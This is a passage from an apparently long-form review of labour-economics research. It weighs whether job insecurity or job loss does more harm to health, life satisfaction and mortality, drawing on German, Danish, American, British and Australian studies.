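Differences in welfare systems probably also explain some of the variation in findings. Americans often lose health insurance along with their jobs, and job losers in Pennsylvania faced a severe recession in the early 1980s. But Denmark publicly funds hospital treatment, and deaths among people who lost their jobs there still rose by 84% in the first year, well within the American range. A safety net doesn't seem to prevent the early rise in deaths, although it may limit the long-term damage. Welfare systems also seem unlikely to explain why researchers found extra deaths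 in Denmark but none in Finland, since both countries have generous welfare states.

The economist Christopher Ruhm found that state-level death rates in the US tend to fall in recessions, which seems to contradict all of this. Sullivan and von Wachter reply that the average worker in a recession may gain some free time without losing much lifetime income. The men in their study lost a lot of income and gained no free time once they were working again.

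### Lost earnings

In the year after the layoff, the Pennsylvanian men earned roughly 40% less than they would have otherwise. Eleven years later they still earned about 15% less. These figures cover only men with some recorded earnings in Pennsylvania every year from 1980 to 1986, so they leave out anyone who stopped working altogether. The average loss over a working life was worth about $200,000 at the time of the layoff. Sullivan and von Wachter valued a year and a half of lost life at about $100,000, which would make the usual estimate of the cost of job loss too low by a third.

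People who worry about losing a job but keep it also keep their pay, so this cost falls mostly on those who lose their jobs. It may also explain why the extra deaths continue for so long. Among the men in the study, 10% lower earnings were associated with a death rate about 5% higher. A permanent loss of 15–20% in earnings would then raise the death rate by 7.5–10%, which is half or more of the long-run increase. When the researchers added each man's change in earnings to their model, the separate effect of the layoff almost disappeared.

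Men who fall ill after a layoff may earn less because they are ill, so Sullivan and von Wachter compared groups of men. Those who had worked in high-paying industries or for large employers could expect to lose more pay on leaving, whatever their health, and groups with larger expected losses had larger increases in deaths. The researchers don't claim to have proved that lower earnings cause the deaths. In Sweden, earnings losses lasted a long time but the extra deaths did not, which is another reason to be cautious about that explanation.

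The economist Ann Huff Stevens writes that researchers have also linked job loss to less stable employment, a higher risk of divorce, fewer children, and worse health, schooling and job prospects for the workers' children.

### How much of this is really insecurity?

People who think that insecurity does more harm can reply that closure studies don't compare job loss with secure work. The comparison group in the Pennsylvania study included men who kept their jobs during a deep recession at firms that had shed at least 30% of their workers. Many of them must have feared that they would be next. If that fear shortened their lives, it would have raised deaths in the comparison group and made job loss look less harmful than it is. The study would not have shown the harm of insecurity at all.

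Sullivan and von Wachter found little sign that insecurity raised the death rate of men who kept their jobs. If it had, the gap in death rates between these men and colleagues who left the same firm should have been smaller than the gap in the main comparison, and it wasn't. This is some of the best evidence that insecurity did not kill these men at anything like the rate that job loss did. It is not conclusive, because most of the larger industrial employers were unionised or laid off their newest workers first, so long-serving men who stayed may have felt fairly safe. Insecure workers in the comparison group are less of a problem in Browning and Heinesen's Danish study, which excluded workers at shrinking plants.

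The months before a closure are a bigger difficulty, because the Danish researchers start counting deaths in the November before the plant closes. The 84% rise in the first year therefore includes men who died while still employed and waiting for the closure. The researchers also adjusted for hospital stays three to five years before closure but not for more recent ones, because a failing plant might already have damaged its workers' health. This is a sensible way to measure the full harm of a closure, but it counts the harm from waiting as harm from job loss. Von Scheve and colleagues found in 2013 that people's emotions worsened before they became unemployed, even though their life satisfaction did not.

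Waiting for the layoff can't explain the whole rise in deaths, because the Pennsylvanian study left out men who died in the year of the layoff and still found a large increase afterwards. But the men still faced insecurity then, as they changed jobs more often and their earnings were less steady. One explanation of scarring is that people who have lost one job keep fearing they will lose the next.

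Employment and death records also don't measure workers' fear of losing their jobs. A Danish worker who spent ten anxious years at a plant that never shrank or closed is in the comparison group, and if the worry damaged his health, including him makes the harm from job loss look smaller.

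## The case that prospects matter more than having a job

The third view is that harm comes from poor prospects, with or without a job, whereas the first two views group people by whether they have one. An employee who expects to be dismissed and never rehired may be worse off than an unemployed person who expects an offer next month. If so, neither insecurity nor job loss is always worse.

### Five groups of German workers

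Rätzel and Knabe (2010), in *Better an insecure job than no job at all?*, tested this with the German panel for 1987 to 2006. They studied people aged 25 to 55 who were either employees or registered as unemployed. Besides its question to employees about job security, the panel asks unemployed people whether finding an appropriate position would be easy, difficult or almost impossible. The two economists compared five groups with employees who were "somewhat concerned":

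| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, not concerned at all | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| Employees, very concerned | −0.49 | −0.31 |
| Unemployed, new job easy to find | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Unemployed, new job difficult to find | −1.10 | −0.77 |
| Unemployed, new job almost impossible to find | −1.47 | −0.99 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except those for unemployed people who thought a new job would be easy to find.

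The figures are coefficients from a fixed-effects logit model, which sets a cut-off for each person and estimates how circumstances change the odds that the person reports satisfaction above it. Each coefficient is a change in the log of those odds, not in points on the 0-to-10 scale. Going from somewhat to very concerned cuts a man's odds by almost 40%, and going from somewhat concerned to unemployed with difficult prospects cuts them by two-thirds.

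Within a column, the coefficients show the order of the groups and the relative size of the gaps. They don't show how many points anyone lost, so they can't be used in the population formula. The larger coefficients for men also don't prove that men suffer more, because the size of a logit coefficient depends partly on how much of the variation in each sample the model leaves unexplained.

Judging by the coefficient for household income, going from somewhat to very concerned about job security lowers a man's satisfaction as much as losing about 60% of his household income. That figure seems too high, and it probably reflects how weakly satisfaction follows yearly changes in income more than how bad insecurity is.

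### Which unemployed people?

When Rätzel and Knabe left expectations out of the model, they found, as usual, that unemployment does great harm (−1.01 for men and −0.80 for women). With expectations included, whether insecure employees or unemployed people are worse off depends on how easily the unemployed people expect to find a job. Male employees who were very concerned about their job security were 0.54 worse off than unemployed men who thought a new job would be easy to find, a gap well beyond chance. The gap for women was 0.38, just short of statistical significance if the two estimates are independent. But very concerned employees of both sexes were much better off than unemployed people who thought finding a job would be difficult or almost impossible.

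Rätzel and Knabe's conclusion that unemployment itself is not what lowers wellbeing goes too far, because their comparison group was employees who were already somewhat worried about their jobs. Wellbeing was 0.35 lower among unemployed men with good job prospects than among employees with no job worries.

Knabe and Rätzel's earlier paper, *Scarring or Scaring?* (2008), uses the German panel for 1984 to 2005. Only about one unemployed person in twenty thought a new job would be easy to find. Two-thirds said it would be difficult, and more than a quarter said almost impossible. So for about 95% of unemployed Germans, the figures support the view that job loss does more harm than even severe worry. The exception, for those who expect to find work easily, matters most for people whose skills are in demand, and someone whose whole occupation is shrinking because of AI is unlikely to be one of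 them.

The outlook also gets worse with time out of work. Among people who had been unemployed for less than a third of the previous three years, 16% thought finding a job was almost impossible, compared with 40% of those unemployed for more than two-thirds of that time. This may help explain why life satisfaction barely recovered in the German men Clark and colleagues followed through unemployment. The men may have been getting used to life without work while losing hope of finding any, though neither team tested that.

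### Whether the scar is fear of the next spell

The idea of scarring in this literature goes back to *Scarring* (Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey, 2001), which found lower life satisfaction among Germans with more past unemployment. Knabe and Rätzel suggested that this is because people judge their future prospects by their past. Among employees who had spent little or none of the previous three years unemployed, 14% were very concerned about their job security, compared with 33% of those who had been unemployed for most of that time. If this fear explains the scarring effect, the effect should shrink once the model includes expectations.

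The scar did shrink, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusion. When the researchers compared different people with each other, adding expectations reduced the scar for men back in work from −0.71 to −0.49, so fear accounted for about a third of it. In the fixed-effects model the scar fell from −0.21 to −0.12, but even the −0.21 was not statistically significant. Women back in work were more satisfied if they had been unemployed for longer, which is the opposite of a scar. The best support comes from men who were still unemployed, for whom the effect of past unemployment fell from a statistically significant −0.40 to an insignificant −0.16. In the journal version, Knabe and Rätzel (2011) still concluded that past unemployment "scars" because it "scares".

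*Scarred from the past or afraid of the future?*, an analysis of job satisfaction among European employees in 2006 and 2007, supports the same view. Past unemployment no longer had a statistically significant effect once the model included the perceived risk of future unemployment. But the data are a single snapshot, so they can't separate the effect of fear from that of a lasting tendency to be dissatisfied.

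Knabe later helped to show that fear of future unemployment can't fully explain the scar. In *Looking Back in Anger?*, Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2019) studied unemployed Germans as they retired and found that some of the scar remained, even though pensioners no longer have to fear dismissal.

### Odds of finding a job in Australia

In January 2009 the football manager Luiz Felipe Scolari said that losing his job at Chelsea wouldn't worry him, because he would always find another. Chelsea dismissed him a month later, and within months he was coaching in Uzbekistan. Green (2009) uses him in *Job Insecurity, Employability, Unemployment and Well-Being* to illustrate the view that prospects matter more than having a job, but grants that his wealth may also have kept him calm.

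Green used the first seven years of the Australian panel (HILDA), which asks for percentages instead of words like "difficult". Employees estimate their chance of losing their job in the next 12 months, *p*, and the chance that their next job would be at least as good in pay and benefits, *q*. Unemployed people estimate their chance of finding a suitable job within 12 months, *r*. His fixed-effects estimates for men, in points of life satisfaction from 0 to 10, are:

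employee: −0.23p − 0.28p(1 − q) − 0.12(1 − q)

unemployed: −0.77 + 0.57r

Both are relative to a man who is sure he will keep his job and sure he could replace it. The middle term for employees reflects the idea that a threat to a job hurts more when the job would be hard to replace. The table applies the estimates to six cases.

| Position | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Sure to lose job, sure to find one as good | −0.23 | −0.25 |
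| Sure to lose job, average prospects | −0.38 | −0.32 |
| Sure to lose job, no chance of one as good | −0.64 | −0.45 |
| Unemployed, sure to find a suitable job | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| Unemployed, average prospects | −0.39 | −0.27 |
| Unemployed, no chance of a suitable job | −0.77 | −0.57 |

With average job prospects, a man who is certain he will lose his job is as badly off as an unemployed man. In the published version of *Unpacking the misery multiplier*, Green (2011) reports that raising an unemployed person's chance of finding a job from zero to 100% removes around three-quarters of the harm of unemployment. A similar rise in prospects cuts the harm that job insecurity does to men by more than half.

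But hardly any employees are certain of losing their jobs. Among those who saw any risk, the most common estimate was 10%. For a man with average prospects, a 10% risk lowers life satisfaction by only about 0.03 points, and he would have to live with it for about ten years to lose as much as he would in one year of unemployment. This is much milder than the severe, lasting worry that Burchell had in mind, so the comparison with unemployment depends heavily on what counts as "insecure".

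Unemployed Australians were also more hopeful than unemployed Germans. Just over one in five were sure they would find a suitable job within a year, and the average estimate of the chance was 66%. Part of the difference must come from the questions, because people are more likely to expect to find a job within a year than to expect to find one easily.

Prospects matter less for men's mental health. A man who was sure of losing his job scored 3.9 points lower on the 0-to-100 scale even if he was equally sure of finding another as good, and worse prospects lowered his score almost no further. With average prospects, his score was 4.1 points lower, compared with 3.3 for an unemployed man. For unemployed men, good prospects halved the drop, from 5.0 points to 2.5. So on this measure the third view holds for men who have lost their jobs, but not for men who are afraid of losing them.

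The same pattern appears in Green's estimates of how much job-finding chances would have to improve to offset greater insecurity. Policies that make dismissal easier while helping people into new jobs rely on this trade-off. If employees' average perceived risk of losing their job rose from 10% to 11%, job-finding chances would have to rise by 1.5 percentage points for men and 2.5 for women to keep average life satisfaction unchanged. To keep men's mental health unchanged, they would have to rise by 12.7 points. Green warns that these estimates are imprecise.

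Prospects may also explain why some studies, such as Glavin's in the United States, find that insecurity does less harm to younger workers. Australian employees under 35 put their chance of finding an equally good job at 71% on average, compared with 60% among older employees. Once Green took prospects into account, he found no consistent difference in how much insecurity or unemployment hurt the two age groups.

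### Following jobseekers month by month

The German Job Search Panel covers the months between yearly interviews. Employees in Germany must register as jobseekers at least three months before they expect their job to end, and only about 60% of those who register become unemployed. The rest keep their jobs or move straight to new ones, so they make a natural comparison group. The researchers recruited almost 1,900 registered jobseekers and later almost 1,000 more (Stephan, Hetschko and colleagues, 2023, *Das „German Job Search Panel“*). Between 2017 and 2021, participants answered monthly questions through a smartphone app, and some also sent in hair samples.

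*The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective, and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues, 2022) compared people's last month in work with their first month out of it. People who lost their jobs through mass layoffs or closures became less satisfied with their lives, even though they had known for months that this might happen. Their mood and sense of purpose did not change. Their satisfaction did not recover over the first months of unemployment. If only the outlook mattered, a loss that people already expected should have changed little, so the drop in satisfaction counts against the strongest version of the third view.

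A later analysis of the same panel supports a weaker version of this claim. Using more than 23,000 monthly observations of 1,540 people, Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining interindividual differences in unemployment-related changes in subjective well-being* that unemployment was especially bad for the life satisfaction of people with poor re-employment expectations. People with good expectations were more satisfied with some parts of life, such as leisure, than when they had been employed. The researchers had also expected inner resources, such as a sense of autonomy, to protect people, but these generally made no difference.

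Hair samples provide a physical measure of stress. Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so the three centimetres nearest the scalp record roughly three months of cortisol. In *Unemployment and hair cortisol as a biomarker of chronic stress* (2022), Lawes, Hetschko and colleagues analysed data from 526 people. Average cortisol was highest at the first measurement, when everyone still had a job but might soon lose it, and then fell whether or not they became unemployed. The study had no comparison group of workers whose jobs had never been under threat, so it can't show how far above normal that first reading was.

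Becoming unemployed made no difference to cortisol on average. The researchers then divided the unemployed by how they rated their own chances of starting a paid job within three months, counting 60% or more as high. The two groups had similar cortisol during the first three months of unemployment. But among people who had been unemployed for four to six months, those with low expectations had about two-thirds more cortisol than those with high expectations, after allowing for their starting levels (p = 0.014). Compared with people who had stayed in work throughout, the pessimists had more cortisol and the optimists less, but neither difference was clearly beyond chance.

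### Accurate expectations and passing moods

This evidence relies on people's own forecasts, which are fairly good. Rätzel and Knabe compared people's answers with their later employment records. They estimate that more than half of employees who are very concerned about losing their job lose it within ten years, compared with about a fifth of those who aren't concerned. Unemployed people who expect to find a job easily spend a little over a year out of work on average, compared with 1.8 years for those who expect difficulty and 6.8 years for those who think it almost impossible. Australian employees overestimate their risk of losing their job and are slightly too hopeful about replacing it, but both expectations still predict what happens.

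These durations don't match the wellbeing figures well, though. Moving from "easy" to "difficult" adds less than a year of unemployment but lowers men's coefficient by 1.15. Moving from "difficult" to "almost impossible" adds five years but lowers it by only 0.37. Perhaps wellbeing depends on having some firm hope of a job, and worse prospects matter less once that hope is gone. Or perhaps some people say "difficult" because they are already unhappy.

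Accurate forecasts don't rule out this second explanation. Depression may make a man rate his life lower, think nobody will hire him and take longer to find work. A fixed-effects model can't remove the effect of depression that comes and goes. Knabe and Rätzel concede in a footnote that lower satisfaction and lower optimism could be two signs of the same emotional state, and that their data can't test this directly. They still think a causal link is more plausible, partly because past unemployment does predict future unemployment, which makes the fear reasonable, though low mood could still make a reasonable fear stronger.

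Mood does seem to affect people's answers. *Subjective well-being around retirement*, which also uses the German panel, reports that unemployed people underestimate how satisfied they will be in future. In the hair-cortisol study, when everyone still had a job, people who would later be unemployed but hopeful reported less stress than people who would stay in work, by 11 points out of 100. Some of them may have been calmer to begin with. However, their cortisol was no lower at that stage, so a calm start doesn't easily explain the later gap in cortisol.

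Clark, Georgellis and Sanfey also found some evidence that the people whose wellbeing fell most when they became unemployed were less likely to be unemployed a year later. This counts against the idea that gloom explains everything. If low mood were mainly what kept people out of work, these people should have been more likely to be unemployed.

Mood probably accounts for part of the gap between hopeful and hopeless unemployed people, but it is hard to say how much. Studies of job loss can use plant closures, but none of these researchers had a similar outside event that changed only people's chances of finding work.

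## The case for counting everyone who worries

People who take the fourth view accept that a year out of work harms a person more than a year of worry. But they expect insecurity to do more harm in total when a government adds up everyone's losses.

### Eight worried workers for each unemployed one

The German study by Mikucka and colleagues has the figures this sum needs. Across 84,219 interviews between 2002 and 2020, people were worried about their jobs in 39.5% and unemployed in 5.0%, or about eight worried workers for each unemployed person. Current worry cost 1.92 points of mental health and unemployment 4.62, so a year of unemployment did as much immediate harm as 2.4 years of worry. For a single year, the population formula gives average losses of:

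worry: 0.395 × 1.92 = 0.76 points

unemployment: 0.050 × 4.62 = 0.23 points

For mental health, the total loss from worry is more than three times the total loss from unemployment. For physical health, where the losses are 1.57 and 3.18 points, it is nearly four times as large. Sampling error can't reverse the result, because the ratio for mental health is still 2.3 at the least favourable ends of both confidence intervals. If worry stayed the same, unemployed people would have to make up about 16% of interviews for the totals to match.

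The sample may be biased toward this view, though. The researchers kept only people they could follow for at least nine years, about 9% of the original respondents, and they suspect that these people had steadier jobs and better health than the rest. If unemployed people were more likely to drop out, the 5.0% figure is too low.

### What past worry leaves behind

The sum so far covers only the harm people suffer while they are worried or out of work, and leaves out what remains afterwards. If *C* is the number of yearly interviews so far at which someone reported worry, the results from Mikucka and colleagues imply a lasting loss of mental health of roughly:

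0.39C − 0.017C²

The subtracted term makes each further year add less. The first year of worry adds nearly 0.4 points, the fourth under 0.3 and the tenth less than 0.1. The researchers compare these losses with the ordinary decline in health with age among people who always felt secure:

| Years of worry | Lasting loss, mental health | Same as ageing by | Lasting loss, physical health | Same as ageing by |
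|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 points | about 1 year | 0.5 points | about 1 year |
| 4 | 1.3 points | 3.9 years | 1.6 points | 2.6 years |
| 14 | 2.2 points | 6.6 years | 2.7 points | 4.5 years |

Half the respondents reported worry at four or more interviews. Across all interviews, the average respondent had 3.1 past years of worry and 0.4 of unemployment. After allowing for how widely those counts vary, the lasting loss averages about 0.84 points for worry and 0.18 for unemployment. Adding the immediate harm brings the totals to 1.6 and 0.4, so the total for worry is now about four times as large.

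The lasting part of that sum is less certain than the rest. The count of worried years can only go up, so the model does not allow a scar to fade after the first three years of recovery. The predicted loss also peaks at about twelve years of worry, after which the model predicts that more worry improves health. That must come from the shape of the curve the researchers chose, since only about 5% of people reached fourteen years.

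Later years of worry may add less harm because people become desensitised, or because workers who cope badly with worry leave their jobs, which would leave those who bear it best with the highest counts. Mikucka and colleagues found no clear sign of the same flattening for unemployment. *How self-perceived job insecurity affects health* gives some support for treating the harm of becoming worried separately from the harm of staying worried. This mediation analysis found a different effect for each, but it used the same German panel, so it isn't independent confirmation.

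### Counting only the very concerned

All these totals count anyone who said they were "somewhat concerned" about their job. Readers could reasonably question whether that level of worry belongs in the same total as unemployment.

Luechinger, Meier and Stutzer (2009) report in *Why Does Unemployment Hurt the Employed?* that between 1984 and 2004 an average of 13% of West German workers outside the civil service chose the stronger answer, "very concerned", compared with 2% of civil servants. That is about 12% of all workers. It would be about 10% of interviews in the sample used by Mikucka and colleagues, which included some people without jobs.

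The main results don't show how much more harm severe worry does than mild worry. As a rough guide, Rätzel and Knabe found that going from "not concerned at all" to "very concerned" lowered life satisfaction about twice as much as going to "somewhat concerned". If the same holds for mental health, very concerned workers lose about 3 points. The table uses both this estimate and the average loss for all worried workers.

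| Who counts | Share of interviews | Loss per person | Average loss across everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | 5.0% | 4.62 | 0.23 |
| All worried workers | 39.5% | 1.92 | 0.76 |
| Very concerned only, at the average loss | 10% | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| Very concerned only, at the larger loss | 10% | 3.0 | 0.31 |

So severe worry alone does about as much total harm as unemployment, and perhaps a third more. Worry's total is much larger only when the "somewhat concerned" are included, and they account for around 60% of it on these assumptions. The comparison is crude because the share of very concerned workers comes from an earlier period than the job losses.

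In *Boon or Bane?*, Clark, Knabe and Rätzel (2008) merged the two answers because they doubted that people could tell the similar German phrases apart. Yet Rätzel and Knabe found a wide gap in satisfaction between the people who gave each answer, so respondents must see some difference. Workers who gave either answer were at greater risk of unemployment. In *Boon or Bane?*, 5.0% of them were unemployed a year later, compared with 1.7% of other workers, though 90% of the worried workers were still in work.

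The choice of scale matters about as much as the definition of worry. *Boon or Bane?* measures life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and covers 1984 to 2006. At the average regional unemployment rate of 11%, worried men were about 0.30 points less satisfied than secure men, and unemployed men about 1.2 points less. A year of unemployment therefore does men about as much harm as four years of worry, rather than 2.4. With 53% of employees worried and 11% of the labour force unemployed, the total harm from worry about equals the total from unemployment for men, and is about 30% larger for women. With the shares from 2002 to 2020, the total from worry is about double the total from unemployment for men. These estimates hold household income constant, so they leave out the harm from lost pay, which would shift the comparison towards job loss.

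Counting heads therefore favours insecurity most clearly when unemployment is low, mild worry counts and the outcome is mental health.

### When other people lose their jobs

The sums above treat worry and unemployment as separate problems, but rising unemployment also hurts people who still have jobs. Luechinger and colleagues investigated why. Crime, higher taxes and sympathy for the unemployed should affect everyone in a region, whereas fear of losing a job should affect only people who could lose theirs. German civil servants are a useful comparison because the state can dismiss them only after a criminal conviction that brings at least a year in prison, or six months for offences against state security.

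The researchers used 104,258 yearly observations of 19,022 West German workers to track how each person's life satisfaction changed as regional unemployment moved between 3.7% and 20.2%. They held wages, household income and working hours constant. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered life satisfaction by 0.036 points among private-sector workers and by about 0.025 points among public employees without civil-servant status, with no measurable drop among civil servants.

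A loss of 0.036 points is tiny, but almost every private-sector worker in the region bears it. Between the lowest and highest unemployment rates in the data, it adds up to 0.60 points, which Luechinger and colleagues compare to the effect of becoming unemployed. The private-sector estimate is statistically significant. The difference between private-sector workers and public employees without civil-servant status is not, but the private sector clearly differs from civil servants and other public employees taken together.

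People choose their sector, so civil servants might be calmer or better able to cope. The researchers found that they were, if anything, slightly more willing to take risks than private-sector workers. The result also held when they left out people who had switched sectors and when they allowed the effect of regional unemployment to vary with education, length of service, past unemployment and attitude to risk. Surveys from the United States and 13 European countries show the same broad pattern, but less precisely, and they don't track the same people over time. For the United States, Helliwell and Huang (2014), in *New Measures of the Costs of Unemployment*, estimated that a one-percentage-point rise in local unemployment lowers the wellbeing of people still in work about as much as a 4% fall in household income does.

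In *Boon or Bane?*, each extra percentage point of regional unemployment lowered employed men's life satisfaction by 0.017 points. If one more man in every hundred becomes unemployed, he loses about 1 point, and the 88 or so men still employed lose 1.5 points between them. On the estimates from Luechinger and colleagues, which cover both sexes, those still in work lose about 2.7 points between them. Either way, more than half the harm from an extra job loss falls on people who keep their jobs. This may be the best argument for the fourth view, because it measures the harm that one more job loss adds, whereas the earlier totals include a good deal of worry that exists even in good years.

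It is less clear how much of this spillover comes from fear of losing a job. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel calculate that each extra percentage point of unemployment reduces the share of men who feel secure by 0.75 percentage points. Each man who starts to worry loses 0.36 points of satisfaction, so this explains only about a sixth of the spillover. Most of the rest comes from men whose answer about their own job did not change. Men who said they were not concerned at all lost 0.018 points of satisfaction, while worried men lost only 0.012.

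*Boon or bane?* explains this pattern with a social norm. Unemployment carries less stigma where it is common, so a man who expects to lose his job has a little less to fear. The life satisfaction of unemployed men with poor prospects did not fall when regional unemployment rose. However, the gap between secure and worried men is only borderline significant in the main analysis, and the published version finds the pattern only in men, with no clear relationship for women.

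A simpler reading is that a man may feel safe in his job and still know that it would now be harder to replace. He wouldn't report any worry, but his prospects would be worse, and prospects are what matter on the third view. If so, counting worried workers misses some of the cost of insecurity. Civil servants lost no wellbeing, though crime and taxes affect them too, which suggests that the harm comes from the private labour market but doesn't show that the harm is fear. Clark, Knabe and Rätzel also mention guilt towards colleagues who were laid off, and workers who stay in distressing jobs because they have nowhere else to go.

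### Whether small losses should be added up

A sum over millions of people magnifies small errors. If the estimate for worry were half a point too high, the total would be too high by 0.2 points, nearly as much as the whole total for unemployment. The estimate may well be somewhat too high, because Mikucka and colleagues concede that their method can't fully rule out reverse causation or the effects of bad working conditions. But assuming that the estimate for unemployment is right, more than two-thirds of the estimated effect of worry would have to be spurious for the mental-health totals to match.

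Some critics would object to the sum even if the estimates were perfect, because it gives no extra weight to people who are already badly off. In *Boon or Bane?*, men's average life satisfaction was 7.49 in secure jobs, 6.78 in insecure jobs and 5.33 when unemployed with poor prospects. One common way to add that weight is to use the logarithm of the score, so that a point matters more lower down the scale. Here, this only raises the gap between secure men and unemployed men with poor prospects from 3.0 to 3.4 times the gap between secure and insecure men. The mental-health result would reverse only if a point lost by an unemployed person counted more than three times as much as a point lost by a worried one.

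Some people would accept a weight that large, while others think no number of mild worries can add up to a ruined life. The calculation can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that a mild preference for the worst-off isn't enough to overturn the mental-health result. It would be enough for German men's life satisfaction, where the totals are already level.

These sums leave out deaths, which are a harder problem for this view. After Danish plant closures, extra deaths took an average of about six weeks of life per man over twenty years. If a life satisfaction score of 0 is no better than being dead, that loss is equivalent to roughly 0.8 points of life satisfaction for one year. Including it would raise the harm of a year's unemployment for a German man from 1.2 points to 2.0. If most men who became unemployed faced a similar risk, and if worry did not shorten lives, job loss would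 do more total harm than worry among the men of 1984 to 2006. On the Pennsylvania estimate of a year or more of lost life, it would also do more harm at the lower unemployment of 2002 to 2020.

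## Is it the uncertainty that does the harm?

Adding up the harm from worry makes sense only if the worry causes it. Workers who feel insecure in their jobs have worse wellbeing in nearly every study, but part of the reason may be that people who are already unhappy, or anxious by temperament, are more likely to feel insecure. Working for a failing company may also explain part of the link, because it can be miserable even for people who don't expect to lose their jobs.

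### Worry and poor health feed each other

Green's review for IZA World of Labor describes pooled studies from seven countries in which workers who felt insecure had a 32% higher risk of heart disease than those who felt secure. But the insecure workers also exercised less, and more of them had high blood pressure. Allowing for differences like these cut the extra risk to 19%.

Fixed-effects models can't show whether the worry or the poor health came first. *Dynamic and Reciprocal Relations Between Job Insecurity and Physical and Mental Health* (Rudolph, Shoss and Zacher, 2024) examines the order using monthly surveys of German employees from April 2020 to December 2022. The analysis covers 1,666 people who answered at least three of the 33 surveys. It estimates a separate trend for each person, then tests whether months of unusually high worry come before or after months of unusually poor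 mental health.

The relationship went both ways, and the two effects were about equally strong. For physical health, poorer health also predicted more insecurity a month later, but insecurity did not predict poorer health. One way poor health could lead to insecurity is through managers. Rudolph and colleagues cite research in which insecure workers tended to be more exhausted and supervisors were more willing to recommend exhausted workers for layoff, so fear of losing a job may make the loss more likely.

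The monthly effects were small. A one-point rise on the five-point insecurity scale predicted a mental-health score about 0.3 points lower a month later, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. But the model captures only effects that carry over from one month to the next. If a worker hears a rumour on Monday and sleeps badly all week, both appear in the same survey and the estimate leaves out the connection. The effect of worry on mental health also grew over the 33 months, as Burchell would expect, although the pandemic was not a normal time to measure it.

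Influence in both directions suggests that ordinary estimates overstate the harm from worry, though it doesn't show by how much. In the German mental-health figures, worry would still do more total harm than unemployment unless more than two-thirds of its estimated effect were spurious.

### Before a redundancy

If fear of losing a job causes the harm, mental health should fall before a redundancy mainly among people who expect it. Two recent studies tested this and found opposite results.

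*The Mental Health and Labor Market Effects of Anticipating Job Loss* (Miele, 2024) followed 1,479 British workers through a redundancy, using yearly interviews from Understanding Society. British employers are not allowed to select people for redundancy because of their health, so poor health is less likely to have caused these job losses than ordinary dismissals. Every second year, employees rated how likely they were to lose their job in the next 12 months. The share of these workers who answered "likely" or "very likely" was about 20% in earlier years and 43% at the last interview before the redundancy.

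Miele compared the change in mental health between the last two interviews before the redundancy with the change among similar people who stayed in work. Among the 245 workers who expected to lose their job, scores on the SF-12 mental-health scale fell by 3.3 points, a third of a standard deviation, and the share in severe distress rose by 11 percentage points, from about 10%. The 324 who didn't expect it showed no change. Miele also found no fall in mental health among the partners of workers facing redundancy, which makes it less likely that trouble at home explains the result.

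A fall of 3.3 points is about twice the 1.7 points that people who became unemployed had lost by the interview after their redundancy. This is probably the strongest recent support for Burchell's view, but the two figures come from different groups, because the 1.7 includes people who had not expected to lose their jobs. Among everyone who lost a job, whether or not they had expected to, mental health fell by 1.2 points beforehand.

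The fall was largest for high earners, who had the most pay to lose, but it was also larger where there were many vacancies for each unemployed person. The second finding fits badly with the view that prospects matter most, because workers in those places should have found it easiest to get another job.

Bargain and colleagues studied 4,251 Australian job losses between 2001 and 2022. The Australian panel records the quarter in which each person lost their job, so the researchers could see how mental health changed as the date approached. On a 0-to-100 scale it was 0.7 to 0.9 points below normal for most of the preceding year and 2.1 points below in the last quarter. They then separated people who had put their chance of losing the job at zero from those who had given any higher figure:

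| Quarters before job loss | Saw no risk | Saw some risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| 3 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | −2.1 | −1.2 |

None of the differences between the two columns is statistically significant. Wellbeing fell at least as much among workers who thought their jobs were perfectly safe as among those who saw some danger. Bargain and colleagues suggest that working conditions may have been getting worse for everyone, for example through reduced hours, frozen wages or unpaid leave.

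Another estimate from their model counts against the idea that worry does much damage. Workers who reported some risk at one interview and had not lost their job by the next were only 0.2 points worse off. But by then the worry may have passed, and many had probably reported a very low risk.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most obviously in what they count as expecting to lose a job. In Miele's study, workers had to say it was likely, whereas in Australia a stated risk of 1% was enough. Of the Australians who lost a job, 65% had put the risk above zero at their previous interview, but so had 37% of people who never lost one during the survey. The Australian group will therefore include many people who were barely worried.

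When Bargain and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 50%, the two groups still looked alike. Over the four quarters, mental health averaged 1.2 points below normal for people who had put the risk above 50% and 1.1 points below for the rest. A fall as large as the British one would be about 5 points on the Australian scale. Even allowing for sampling error, the Australian estimates for the more worried group rule out a fall of more than 4 points in any quarter, so the cut-off can't explain the whole gap.

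The British result for people who did not expect to lose their jobs is easier to reconcile with the Australian one. Miele's estimate for this group is close to zero, but with 324 people it is also compatible with a fall of about a tenth of a standard deviation. The average fall among Australians who saw no risk was slightly smaller than that. The two studies conflict over how much worse the effect is for people who expected to lose their jobs.

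Some of the gap between Miele's two groups may come from how close people were to losing their jobs. Their last interview could be a few days before the redundancy or nearly a year before. British employers must give up to 12 weeks' notice, depending on how long someone has worked there, so people interviewed shortly before the end would usually have known it was coming, while many of those interviewed ten months before would not. In the Australian study, mental health was lowest in the last quarter before job loss, whatever people expected. That study avoids the timing problem by comparing people in the same quarter.

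Bargain and colleagues also re-estimated their basic model with yearly data and got broadly similar results. They did this only for the whole sample, so it doesn't show how the two groups would compare in yearly data.

The baselines differ too. Miele measured the fall from one interview, about a year before the last one, and compared it with the change among people who stayed in work. The Australian model compares each person with all their other years in the survey. If some of those years were also anxious, the fall before job loss will look smaller.

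The Australian question covers people who were fired as well as those whose post disappeared. Someone who becomes depressed, works badly and is then fired would show a decline in wellbeing before a job loss they had not predicted. Bargain and colleagues checked whether illness, bereavement or separation could explain the early decline, and found that leaving these events out of the model made little difference. This makes a sudden shock in someone's private life an unlikely explanation, but it is weaker evidence against depression that slowly affects someone's work.

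A last problem with both studies is that people rated their mental health and job security at the same interview. A worker having a bad month may give gloomier answers to both questions, which would exaggerate Miele's result. But the same bias should also have produced a gap in Australia, and there was none.

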